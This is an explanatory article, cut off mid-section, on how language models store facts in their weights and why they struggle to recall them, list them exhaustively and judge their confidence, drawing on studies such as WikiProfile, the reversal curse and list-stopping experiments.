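# Exhaustive recall and calibrated confidence in language models

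## What it means for a model to store facts in its weights

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Any fact the model produces without looking something up must come from the weights, and researchers call knowledge stored this way parametric knowledge. Exhaustive recall means retrieving everything the weights hold on a subject, such as all the winners of a prize. Calibrated confidence means giving each answer a probability that matches how often such answers are right. Both are hard because the weights contain no list of facts to read through and no record of how reliable each fact is.

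### Tokens, probabilities and training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it may handle "learning" as "learn" followed by "-ing" (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "Canis" has a probability of 0.10 and "Major" then has a probability of 0.60, "Canis Major" has a probability of 0.06.

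To generate text, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it always picks the most probable token, repeated runs give much the same answer. More often it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens.

In pretraining, developers start with random weights and train the model on a large set of documents, which for Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure has no separate step for learning facts. A model learns to connect the constellation Antlia with an air pump because the connection reduces its error on sentences about Antlia, and it learns to spell in much the same way.

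A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on example answers, then use preference tuning, which rewards the answers people prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to one prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the comparison depends on tone and not on facts. The prompt asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer apologises and explains, while the other advises the student to claim to have been busy.

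Facts can also reach an answer from outside the weights. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, from contextual memory, which is the content of the prompt and conversation, and external memory, such as documents found by search. A chatbot with web access can look up a list of constellations. A closed-book test removes search, tools and supplied sources, so the model must rely on its weights.

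### How a matrix can hold a fact

The associative-memory account, one of several that Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) review in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, gives the simplest picture of how numbers can hold a fact. Inside the model, pieces of text become vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Let k₁ be the vector for a cue ("Antlia represents") and v₁ the vector for its answer ("an air pump"). On this account a weight matrix amounts to a sum over all such pairs:

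W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

If the cue vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, multiplying W by the cue k₁ gives back its answer, v₁, plus a little interference from the other pairs. But W is a single grid of sums, and many different sets of pairs add up to the same grid, so nobody can determine the pairs from W alone.

Ravfogel and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the vector for a subject already contains all its attributes, superimposed, and a small network selects the relevant one. They trained one-layer models on artificial facts, froze that small network and gave it suitably built vectors for a new set of facts. It answered correctly without retraining, so it had learned to select attributes rather than memorising the old facts. Their evidence from full-sized models is preliminary, and earlier work on such models mostly supports the older account,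 in which the middle layers are the main store. The dispute matters less for making lists, because in both accounts the lookup starts from a subject and ends at an attribute. Someone could ask the model whether each possible subject is a constellation, but they would have to supply the list of subjects.

### One request, put to a database and to a model

Suppose someone asks for a list of the 88 constellations. The number is exact because the International Astronomical Union (IAU) agreed on the list at its first General Assembly, in Rome in 1922, according to the IAU's *The Constellations*.

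A database of constellations can hold one row for each. A query scans the rows, prints each name and counts them. If an operator has deleted Pyxis by mistake, the count is 87 instead of 88, and comparing the names with the IAU's list shows which one is missing. Detecting the error requires that outside count or list, because a scan shows only the rows that are present. But the scan is exact, and it retrieves obscure constellations as easily as famous ones.

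A model asked to list the constellations receives the request as a string of tokens. It computes probabilities for the first name, and the software picks one, perhaps Andromeda. The model then computes probabilities for the second name from the request plus "Andromeda", and the process repeats for each later name. The model also predicts any opening line, such as "Here are the 88 constellations", before it generates the names, and it predicts the token that ends the answer. If Pyxis never gets enough probability to be picked, the list omits it, and no step compares the list with a total.

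*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between lookup and prediction. A user can list everything a database contains, whereas a language model "assigns probability to everything". The paper's examples come from GPT-3, then one of the largest models. It continued "Alan Turing was born in" with "London" at 83%, which is correct. It continued "Alan Turing married" with a woman's name at 21%, although Turing never married, a fact that the public database Wikidata records explicitly. When prompted for winners of the Turing Award, a prize in computer science, it produced two of the 73 winners at the time and one false name. Going further down the model's ranking would have turned up more winners but also more false names, with no way to tell where to stop.

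GPT-3 is long out of date, so its particular mistakes are weak evidence about current models. The argument about lookup depends instead on models writing by predicting the next token, which newer models still do.

A model can try to check its list afterwards by taking the names it has written as input and predicting what is missing, and this works with tiny sets. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) describes a check in which models saw three members of a set of four, such as North, East and South, and had to supply the fourth. The researchers discarded every set on which any model made a mistake, so the remaining sets show that models can name the missing member of such a set, but not how often they do. Three compass points also nearly determine the fourth. When the prompt lists 87 of the 88 constellations, the last name has to come from the same weights that failed to produce it the first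 time, although the new prompt may be a better cue.

The closest thing to a scan is a crawl, which takes the subjects of its next questions from the model's previous answers. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, report that one crawl extracted 101 million statements from GPT-4o-mini for $3,500 before its operators stopped it. In their own small crawls on ancient Babylon, only about a third of the names matched exactly between runs with identical settings, partly because the wording varied.

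### Answering, listing and judging

People can easily conflate three different abilities when they say a model "knows" a subject: answering a question about it, listing everything that belongs to it, and saying how likely an answer is to be right.

A small case from Razniewski and colleagues shows them coming apart. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, GPT-3 gave France 67% and Canada 26%, with a very low score for the United States. LeCun is a citizen of France and the United States. So the model's top answer was right, and a user who wanted one country would have been well served. A user who wanted the full list and took the top two would have got one right name, one wrong name and one omission. The percentages were no help in spotting this, since they put a false answer far above a true one. (Wikidata had a gap here as well: it gave only the French citizenship.)

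Such percentages are also an imperfect measure of confidence. Only one token can come next, so two correct answers have to share the probability. Even a model with perfect information about LeCun could not have given both countries 90%.

A model can also be calibrated without knowing the facts it is asked about. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. A model that answers every question about an obscure star catalogue wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated on those questions but has no useful knowledge of the catalogue.

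Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowledgeBerg* that Mistral-Small-24B wrote the second-best lists of eleven open models but had the second-worst accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same sets. Those questions also require counting and comparing, so weak reasoning may explain part of the gap.

### Precision, completeness and F1

Scoring a list takes at least two numbers, because a list can include false items and leave out true ones. For example, the IAU lists eight constellations whose names begin with A: Andromeda, Antlia, Apus, Aquarius, Aquila, Ara, Aries and Auriga. Suppose a model is asked to name them and answers with Andromeda, Aquarius, Aquila, Aries, Auriga and Argo Navis. Five of the six items are correct. Argo Navis is an old constellation that astronomers have since split into Carina, Puppis and Vela.

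Precision is the share of the given items that are correct, here 5/6, or 83%. Completeness is the share of the reference items that the answer contains, here 5/8, or 62.5%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness)

The formula simplifies to twice the number of correct items divided by the combined length of the two lists, which here is 10/14, or 71%.

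An ordinary average would be too kind to bad strategies. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a textbook page on document search, points out that a system can always reach full completeness by returning everything, which guarantees an ordinary average of at least 50%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Three answers to the request for names in A show the effect:

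| Answer | Precision | Completeness | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda alone | 100% | 12.5% | 56% | 22% |
| The six names above | 83% | 62.5% | 73% | 71% |
| All 88 constellations | 9% | 100% | 55% | 17% |

Adding items never lowers recall but usually lowers precision, and which of the two matters more depends on the user. Stanford NLP contrasts people browsing the web, who want a first page of relevant results, with paralegals, who tolerate many irrelevant documents to avoid missing a relevant one. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a low score doesn't show which of them is low.

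Scoring a list also requires deciding what counts as a match, since an answer may contain "the Great Bear" where the reference has "Ursa Major". For the *KnowledgeBerg* lists, Zhang and colleagues first compared normalised spellings. They then gave the unmatched items to another language model, with instructions to accept aliases and translations and reject anything doubtful. Each item in an answer could match only one reference item, so repeating a name added nothing to the score.

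### Two meanings of "recall"

In document search, "recall" usually means completeness, and Stanford NLP defines it that way. Researchers who study memory use the word differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term from human memory and uses it to mean retrieving a fact that the model has already encoded. Some papers use both senses. Zhang and colleagues call remembering single facts "point-wise recall", but "recall" in their scoring formula means completeness.

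*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a closed-book test of little-known facts on which sources differ, combines the senses in a single scale. It grades an answer as "complete recall" if it contains every reference answer and no wrong one, "partial recall" if it contains only some of them and no wrong one, and "failed recall" if it contains none of them or includes any error. Although five of its names are correct, the six-name answer above would count as failed recall because it includes Argo Navis.

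A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. Here, recall means only producing an encoded fact in answer to a question, and completeness means the share of a reference list that an answer covers, even where the original paper uses another term. Suppose the model that left out Antlia, Apus and Ara can complete one encyclopedia passage with "Antlia" and another with "Apus", but cannot complete one with "Ara". It has then encoded seven of the eight names and recalled five of those seven. As far as this test shows, Ara is missing from the weights, while Antlia and Apus are encoded but were not recalled. Completeness is five out of eight, or 62.5%, whether or not the missing names are encoded.

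## Why a stored fact may not come out when asked for

A database that links the constellation Antlia to an air pump can answer both "What does Antlia represent?" and "Which constellation represents an air pump?" A language model that has encoded the same link may answer one question and fail the other. The outcome depends on how closely the cue, meaning the text before the answer, resembles the passages from which the model learned the fact.

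### Early evidence from invented facts

In 2023 two groups showed this by training models on invented facts. The models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because the researchers knew exactly what the training text contained, which outsiders can't know about a commercial model.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on statements about fictitious people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The models could supply the film when given her name, but when given the film, they were no more likely to produce her name than a random one. The asymmetry was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

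The matrix picture of storage has the same asymmetry. Multiplying the weight matrix by an answer doesn't give back the cue, because that would require the transposed matrix, and the model has no step that transposes its weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in parts 3.1 and 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the biographies but answered fewer than 10% of the test questions. When each person had several biographies with different wording and sentence order, the models answered more than 95%.

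When a model had trained on varied biographies of each person, Allen-Zhu and Li could read the person's attributes from its internal vectors at the person's name. When it had trained on only one biography per person, the attributes depended on the sentences that came before them. A bare question doesn't supply those sentences, which may be why the model fails to recall the fact.

This kind of variety did not enable the models to search backwards, from a person's attributes to the name. They failed almost completely at this, even after practice on such questions, and succeeded only if the training biographies put the attributes before the name. A request for a list, such as everyone born in Princeton, also requires going from an attribute to names.

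### WikiProfile: ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues looked for the same gap in commercial models and real facts. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links a subject to an object that the passage mentions later. One passage describes Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object. Ten questions test each fact:

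- Two encoding questions supply the passage up to the point where Paterson's name should appear. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other ends with a question about the bassist.
- Two direct questions drop the passage and ask who the bassist was, once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday wording.
- Two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band, again in both wordings.
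- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

The researchers drew eight responses to every question, and another language model graded them. Leaving aside vague answers and refusals, the grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

and a model passes the question if g(q) is above 0.5. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues always measured encoding with thinking switched off, because a model could otherwise reason its way to an answer it had not stored. They measured knowing both with and without thinking.

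They ran 13 models, including several that were then at the frontier. Six of them show the range (figures are percentages of all the facts):

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
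| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26% of the facts, and GPT-5 34%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%.) Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for strong models, and that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better.

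Recall does improve with model size. In the same study, Gemma3-1B directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and Gemma3-27B about 47%. Recall failures make up a growing share of errors as models get larger because encoding failures shrink faster.

### Rare facts, reverse questions and multiple choice

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. On this evidence, frontier models have stored most of the rare facts in the benchmark, although earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity.

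Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

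A model could pass the multiple-choice test even if it stored the link between Paterson and the band in only one direction. The reverse question asks which band Paterson co-founded and offers "Love and Money" as one answer. Because the band's name is in the prompt, the model can recall the band's bassist and check for a match. The invented facts used by Berglund and colleagues are better evidence on the direction of storage, because real facts may appear in the training text in both orders.

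Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia's wording with everyday wording and found no significant difference in overall success rates. Some facts may still come out only in one wording and others only in the other, as long as the two groups balance. The result also does not extend to every kind of prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied 31 models using prompts that contained a statement contradicting what the models had memorised. Changing only the phrasing of the question could change how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points.

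### What thinking recovers

When models trained to think before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, and it narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

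This is surprising because the questions need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that thinking makes the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But in the models trained to think, a larger share of the eight responses became correct, and extra variety can't produce that. The second is that thinking lets a model infer the answer from other facts. The third is that the intermediate text acts as a better cue. For example, a model that first writes about the early years of Oasis in Manchester has supplied some of the context in which it learned where the band first played.

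They favour the cue explanation because the gains concentrate on encoded facts and the questions are simple. But they concede that inference would produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact often lacks related facts. The comparison group is also small, because GPT-5 failed to encode only about 5% of the facts, or roughly a hundred.

The benefit may depend on training. When the researchers merely prompted the Gemma models to reason step by step, the models more often got at least one response right but were right less consistently.

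### Could the encoding test overstate what is stored?

The conclusion that recall is the obstacle rests on the 95–98% encoding figure, which comes from a lenient test. The encoding questions supply a passage of 116 words on average, and a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions. To count as knowing the fact, it must pass all four of another set. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned blog post, points out that a loose test of storage and a strict test of retrieval will always leave some gap between them.

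Suppose a model passed each question with probability 0.85, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two encoding questions for 98% of facts (1 − 0.15²) and all four of the other questions for 52% (0.85⁴), a gap of 46 points even though no question was harder than any other. Real results are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect, but some of the measured gap must come from the counting rule.

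The blog post argues that the size of the gap is less trustworthy than its shape, a small difference between rare and popular facts on encoding and a large one on recall. The counting rule can also produce that shape. If the model again passes each question independently, at a rate of 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones, the encoding test would give 99.5% and 95%, close to the figures for Gemini-3-Pro, while the four-question test would give 75% and 35%.

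A fairer comparison uses only questions with the same answer. The direct questions ask for the object, as the encoding questions do, and differ mainly in leaving out the passage. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of its encoded facts. That rate is still substantial, though it is about half the rate when the reverse questions are included.

The passage might prompt a stored fact, or it might contain enough information for a good guess. To guard against guessing, Calderon and colleagues kept the answer out of the passage and instructed the model that selected the facts to reject easy completions, such as the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, which rules out occasional lucky answers. Gemma3-1B saw the same passages but encoded only 14.3% of the facts,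 so the passages don't contain enough information for just any model to guess the answers.

These replies leave some room for doubt, because a strong model knows far more than Gemma3-1B about bands, places and dates. It can therefore infer more from the same passage, and can make the same inference eight times out of eight. A direct check would test a model on the same kind of passage about events after its training and count how often it passes. The overstatement is probably small for an answer like "Bobby Paterson", which is hard to guess from the passage, but it could be larger for a genre or a nationality.

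The selection of facts matters at least as much. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would give measurable results. The 95–98% figure therefore describes fairly prominent Wikipedia facts and can't be generalized to everything in the training data.

The meaning of "stored" is also open to question. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on single biographies would pass an encoding test, since they could continue the text. Yet they failed because of how training had stored the facts, and better training data fixed the problem. This counts as a recall failure under the WikiProfile definition, but the remedy may still lie in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues list adding question-and-answer pairs to the pretraining data as a possible remedy.

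### Supplying only the first token

A cue much smaller than a whole passage leaves less room for guessing from context. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started the model's response with only the first token of the correct answer, then let the model continue by always choosing the most probable next token. They compared this with the model's unaided answer to the same question, using 16 open models and three English question sets. Their main results cover only answers of two or more tokens, because the cue would reveal a one-token answer in full.

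The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, made 4,628 errors on 12,253 questions, and the cue corrected 46% of them. It also made 5.5% of the correct answers wrong. The share of errors corrected was only slightly lower in the largest models, which made fewer errors without the cue.

The cue helped only when it was correct. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In checks on two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points.

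But a correct first token is also a hint. If the question asks for an Olympic host city and the answer starts with "P", a model could guess Paris without recalling anything about the Games. The first tokens averaged three to four characters, and longer ones helped more. To separate hinting from recall, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer and tried each question with its own first token and with its partner's. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates, and pairs where the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. If the first token worked only as a hint, the model should continue from either one with equal confidence.

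In four models, the continuation from the correct start had the higher confidence in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The weights therefore contain some information that favours the right answer, even when the model would hardly ever have started it unaided. The margin is modest, so part of the improvement comes from the hint.

Sok and colleagues also had the models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. Llama-3.1 8B got at least one attempt right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat one correct attempt as a sign that the model has encoded the fact. This standard is looser than WikiProfile's, which excludes thinking from the encoding test, and some correct answers in 16 attempts will be lucky.

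The models could not use this knowledge without help. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the answer it scored highest, accuracy rose only about as much as with an ordinary search over likely continuations. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident when continuing from the first character it ranked highest than from the correct one.

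### Restricting answers to known names

Another way to help is to restrict the model to possible answers. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, took lists of names from a public database and blocked any token that would not continue a name on the list. For a question about a footballer's clubs, the list held every entry that the database gives as anyone's team. The model could choose several names, separated by a special token. The method restricted the choice of tokens without changing the model's weights.

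The restriction raised the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3% to 46.0% on 19,137 questions that had an average of two correct answers each. F1 rose from 8.7% to 32.0% on a harder set of 12,200 questions about more specialised subjects. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests underestimate what models have stored.

Part of that underestimate comes from scoring rather than recall. The researchers scored the unrestricted answers by exact match, so "DC Universe and later HBO Max" was marked wrong where the reference had "DC Universe (streaming service)". The restriction forces the model to use the reference spelling, which raises the score even though the model had already named the broadcaster. In other cases the answer itself changed. Asked for the language of an Indian television series, the model answered "Punjabi" when unrestricted and "Hindi", the correct answer, when restricted.

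The list also gives the model information about the kind of answer expected. El Hamdani and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the short lists with a single list of 3.6 million names. The F1 of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 46.0% to 35.8%, only 3.5 points above the unrestricted score, so most of its improvement depended on the shorter lists. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, got most of its improvement from the long list alone, which raised F1 from 20.8% to 29.1%. The short lists raised it to 33.0%.

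On questions where the whole short list fitted into the prompt, the researchers also tried showing the names to the model without restricting its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, F1 was 32.5%, almost the same as with the restriction. The model included more of the right names, with completeness at 39.6% compared with 33.3%, but a larger proportion of the names it gave were wrong, with precision at 27.5% compared with 32.8%.

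## How a model writes a list and when it stops

A request for a list asks a model to recall a fact at every step, avoid the facts it has already written, and stop when none are left. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of a list of k items as a product:

P(list) = P(item 1) × P(item 2 | item 1) × … × P(item k | earlier items) × P(stop | all k items)

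The bar means "given". Each factor depends on the request and on what the model has written so far. The true length of the list affects these factors only if the request includes it or the model's weights encode it. The model can therefore miss an item either by continuing to choose other items or by stopping too soon.

### Promoting answers, then suppressing repeats

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct while the models listed three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They found that both models avoided repeats by retrieving all the answers at each step and then suppressing the ones already listed, rather than by retrieving only new answers.

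Both models process each token in 32 layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the information at the current position. Both parts add their output to a running vector. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability.

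Early decoding applies this final conversion to the output of one part of one layer. If the output of the MLP in layer 20 gets a positive score for "Shanghai", that MLP makes "Shanghai" more likely, and a negative score means it makes "Shanghai" less likely. The method is approximate, especially in early layers, because training fitted the conversion only to the final vector.

Asked for three cities in China, Llama wrote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Averaged over both models and all three subjects, the scores suggest that it reached "Shanghai" like this:

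1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the position where the next answer will go.
2. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise the scores of all three cities, including Beijing.
3. From about layer 27 or 28, attention lowers the score of Beijing, and the MLPs lower it further.
4. In the last few layers, both parts raise the scores of the cities again, especially those not yet on the list, and Shanghai comes out highest.

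For the third city the model repeats the process, now with two names to suppress.

Early decoding shows what each part promotes but not where the information came from. To trace the source, Yan and Jia used attention knockout, setting the attention from the current position to certain earlier tokens to zero and comparing the MLP outputs with and without this change. Cutting attention to the subject made the MLPs promote the answers less. Cutting attention to the earlier answers made the MLPs suppress those answers less, but also promote the new answers less. Each item on a list therefore helps cue the next, though less strongly than the subject does. Wrong items might act as cues too, but Yan and Jia studied only correct lists.

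Yan and Jia kept only lists with three correct answers. Llama produced these for 122 of 168 countries but for only 261 of 2,077 artists, partly because the scoring required exact titles. Their account covers only short, correct lists from two small models, with one prompt template per model and subject.

It also shows less about exhaustive recall than the phrase "all answers" suggests, because it tracked only the three answers that the model went on to write. The scores don't show whether Llama also promoted Chengdu. A model might promote an omitted item at every step but always score another one higher, which would be a failure of selection. It might also never promote the item, either because it failed to recall it or because the item is missing from the weights.

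Suppression could cause omissions. Yan and Jia measured it on the first token of each answer. Several constellations share a first word, so a model that lowers the score of "Canis" after writing "Canis Major" also makes "Canis Minor" less likely. Lists of three cities are too short to show whether this happens in practice.

### Why long lists are rarely complete

Models leave items out of lists even when they don't need to recall them from memory. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either listed all the words that fitted the rule or judged each word separately. Qwen2.5-72B scored an F1 of 0.48 on the lists and 0.77 on the separate judgements. With whole numbers and rules such as "is even", it judged every number correctly, but its lists scored only 0.79.

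The models in these tests answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason before answering, the gap between its judging and its listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning may help less with lists from memory, because a model can go through 15 visible words one by one but can't go through its weights that way.

A low failure rate per item still spoils most long lists, because a list is complete only if every item is there. Suppose a model includes each of the 88 constellations with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a complete list is then p⁸⁸:

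| Chance of including each name | Names missing on average | Chance of a complete list |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.8 | 0.01% |
| 95% | 4.4 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 41% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 92% |

For an even chance of a complete list, the model would have to include each name 99.2% of the time.

The calculation assumes that every name is equally likely to appear, but models recall rare facts less reliably. Suppose a model always includes 78 of the names and includes each of the 10 most obscure ones 56% of the time. The average chance of a name appearing is still 95%, but the chance of a complete list falls from 1.1% to 0.3%. If names appear independently of each other, unequal probabilities always make a complete list less likely than equal ones with the same average.

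The calculation also assumes that including one name has no effect on whether the others are included. A model that has memorised the IAU's list as a passage might reproduce all of it 95% of the time and none of it otherwise, so each name would also appear 95% of the time. Another model might include each name just as often but leave out a different few each time, and so never write a complete list. An inclusion rate of 95% per name is therefore compatible with any chance of a complete list from 0 to 95%. The only way to measure that chance is to generate many lists and count the complete ones.

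Researchers disagree about a similar calculation for long texts. If each token independently has probability e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), arguing that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become more predictable as the text grows. But in *LongProc* (2025), which tests models on carrying out long written procedures, the error rate per entry mostly rose with length, so accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Neither result comes from lists of remembered facts, where earlier items can serve as cues for later ones but the obscure items may well come last.

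Stopping early is the clearest case of a single failure that affects many items. If a model has a 1% chance of stopping after each of the first 87 constellations, it reaches the 88th only 42% of the time, even if it never skips a name.

### Continuing or stopping

After each item in a list, a model can either continue or end its answer. In the most detailed study of this choice, *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text, on pictures of a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape. They asked it, for example, to list the letter inside every heart. After each letter, the model writes either a comma or the token that ends its answer.

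The model has to work out its progress afresh at each token, because information can pass from one token to the next only by moving up a layer, and a running tally would soon run out of layers. To find out how the model represents this progress, Gandikota and colleagues copied internal activity from one run into another. They built the two lists so that the next letter would differ depending on whether the model tracked a count of letters, a set of used panels or a position in the strip. At the layers that held the model's progress, the next letter matched a position, such as "done up to panel 4", in 98% of cases. The model then moved to the nearest matching panel it had not used, usually to the right, or stopped if there was none.

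They also located the attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) that affect whether the model writes a comma or ends the list. Copying these heads' outputs from another run made every finished list continue and 97% of unfinished lists stop.

Here, though, the model can see all the panels, so it can check whether any hearts remain. A model that lists constellations from memory has nothing comparable to check its list against. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that even when the source text is available, a model without a predefined outline has no principled way to tell whether its list is complete.

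A model might instead rely on a forecast of how long its answer will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal values. The probe predicted the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions before the model had written anything, with an average error of 44 tokens, compared with 58 for always guessing the median.

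Merzouk and colleagues then shifted the model's internal values along the direction the probe had found. This changed the average length of its answers to maths problems from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. But they didn't try random directions for comparison, and they leave open whether the model uses the forecast when its internal values aren't shifted. The probe also predicts a number of tokens, so it may capture how long such answers usually are, which is little evidence of how many facts the model has stored.

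The wording of the request also affects where a list ends. *Padding to k* (2026) tested eight models on extracting lists from documents. For the same document, raising the stated minimum from three entries to five added 0.61 entries on average. The extra entries were mostly padding, since models left out 18.2% of the true items when the prompt stated a minimum and 17.0% when it gave no number.

Lists from memory show the same pattern. *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026) compared an open request with a request for 20–30 side effects. Asking for 20–30 made the models write more, but they added few of the side effects they had missed, so completeness barely changed. Precision fell in every model, by between 0.09 and 0.52.

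A correct total, such as 88, could be more useful, provided the model can keep count. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. The typical model lost the exact count at about 50 items, and thinking did not raise the median. But Dai and Fan also tested three of the models on tasks with a running value they could write down, and there the models handled much longer sequences. Numbering a list provides such a value, since the model can read "80" next to the last name. It can then infer from the total that eight names are missing, but not which ones.

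A model's claim to have listed everything is poor evidence that it has. *HypoSpace* (2025) asked models for every hypothesis that fitted a set of observations. GPT-4o found nine of 40 and claimed to have covered the possibilities systematically. This task takes reasoning more than recall, and GPT-4o is an old model, but models also have trouble noticing omissions when they review a finished list. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and found that models caught wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions, which a model can notice only by recalling the missing item.

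### The diary experiment

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stop a list in the right place, using invented diarists with one to eight entries each. Every entry was a separate training document, with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 3" and up to eight short lines such as "Weather: Sunny".

The fine-tuned models came from three families, OPT, Pythia and Flan-T5, and ranged from 7 million to about 3 billion parameters. The training sets covered 1,000 to 64,000 diarists. For 90% of the diarists, training also included a request for all their entries in order, with the full answer. The test used the remaining 10%. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every entry, with nothing extra and no mistakes.

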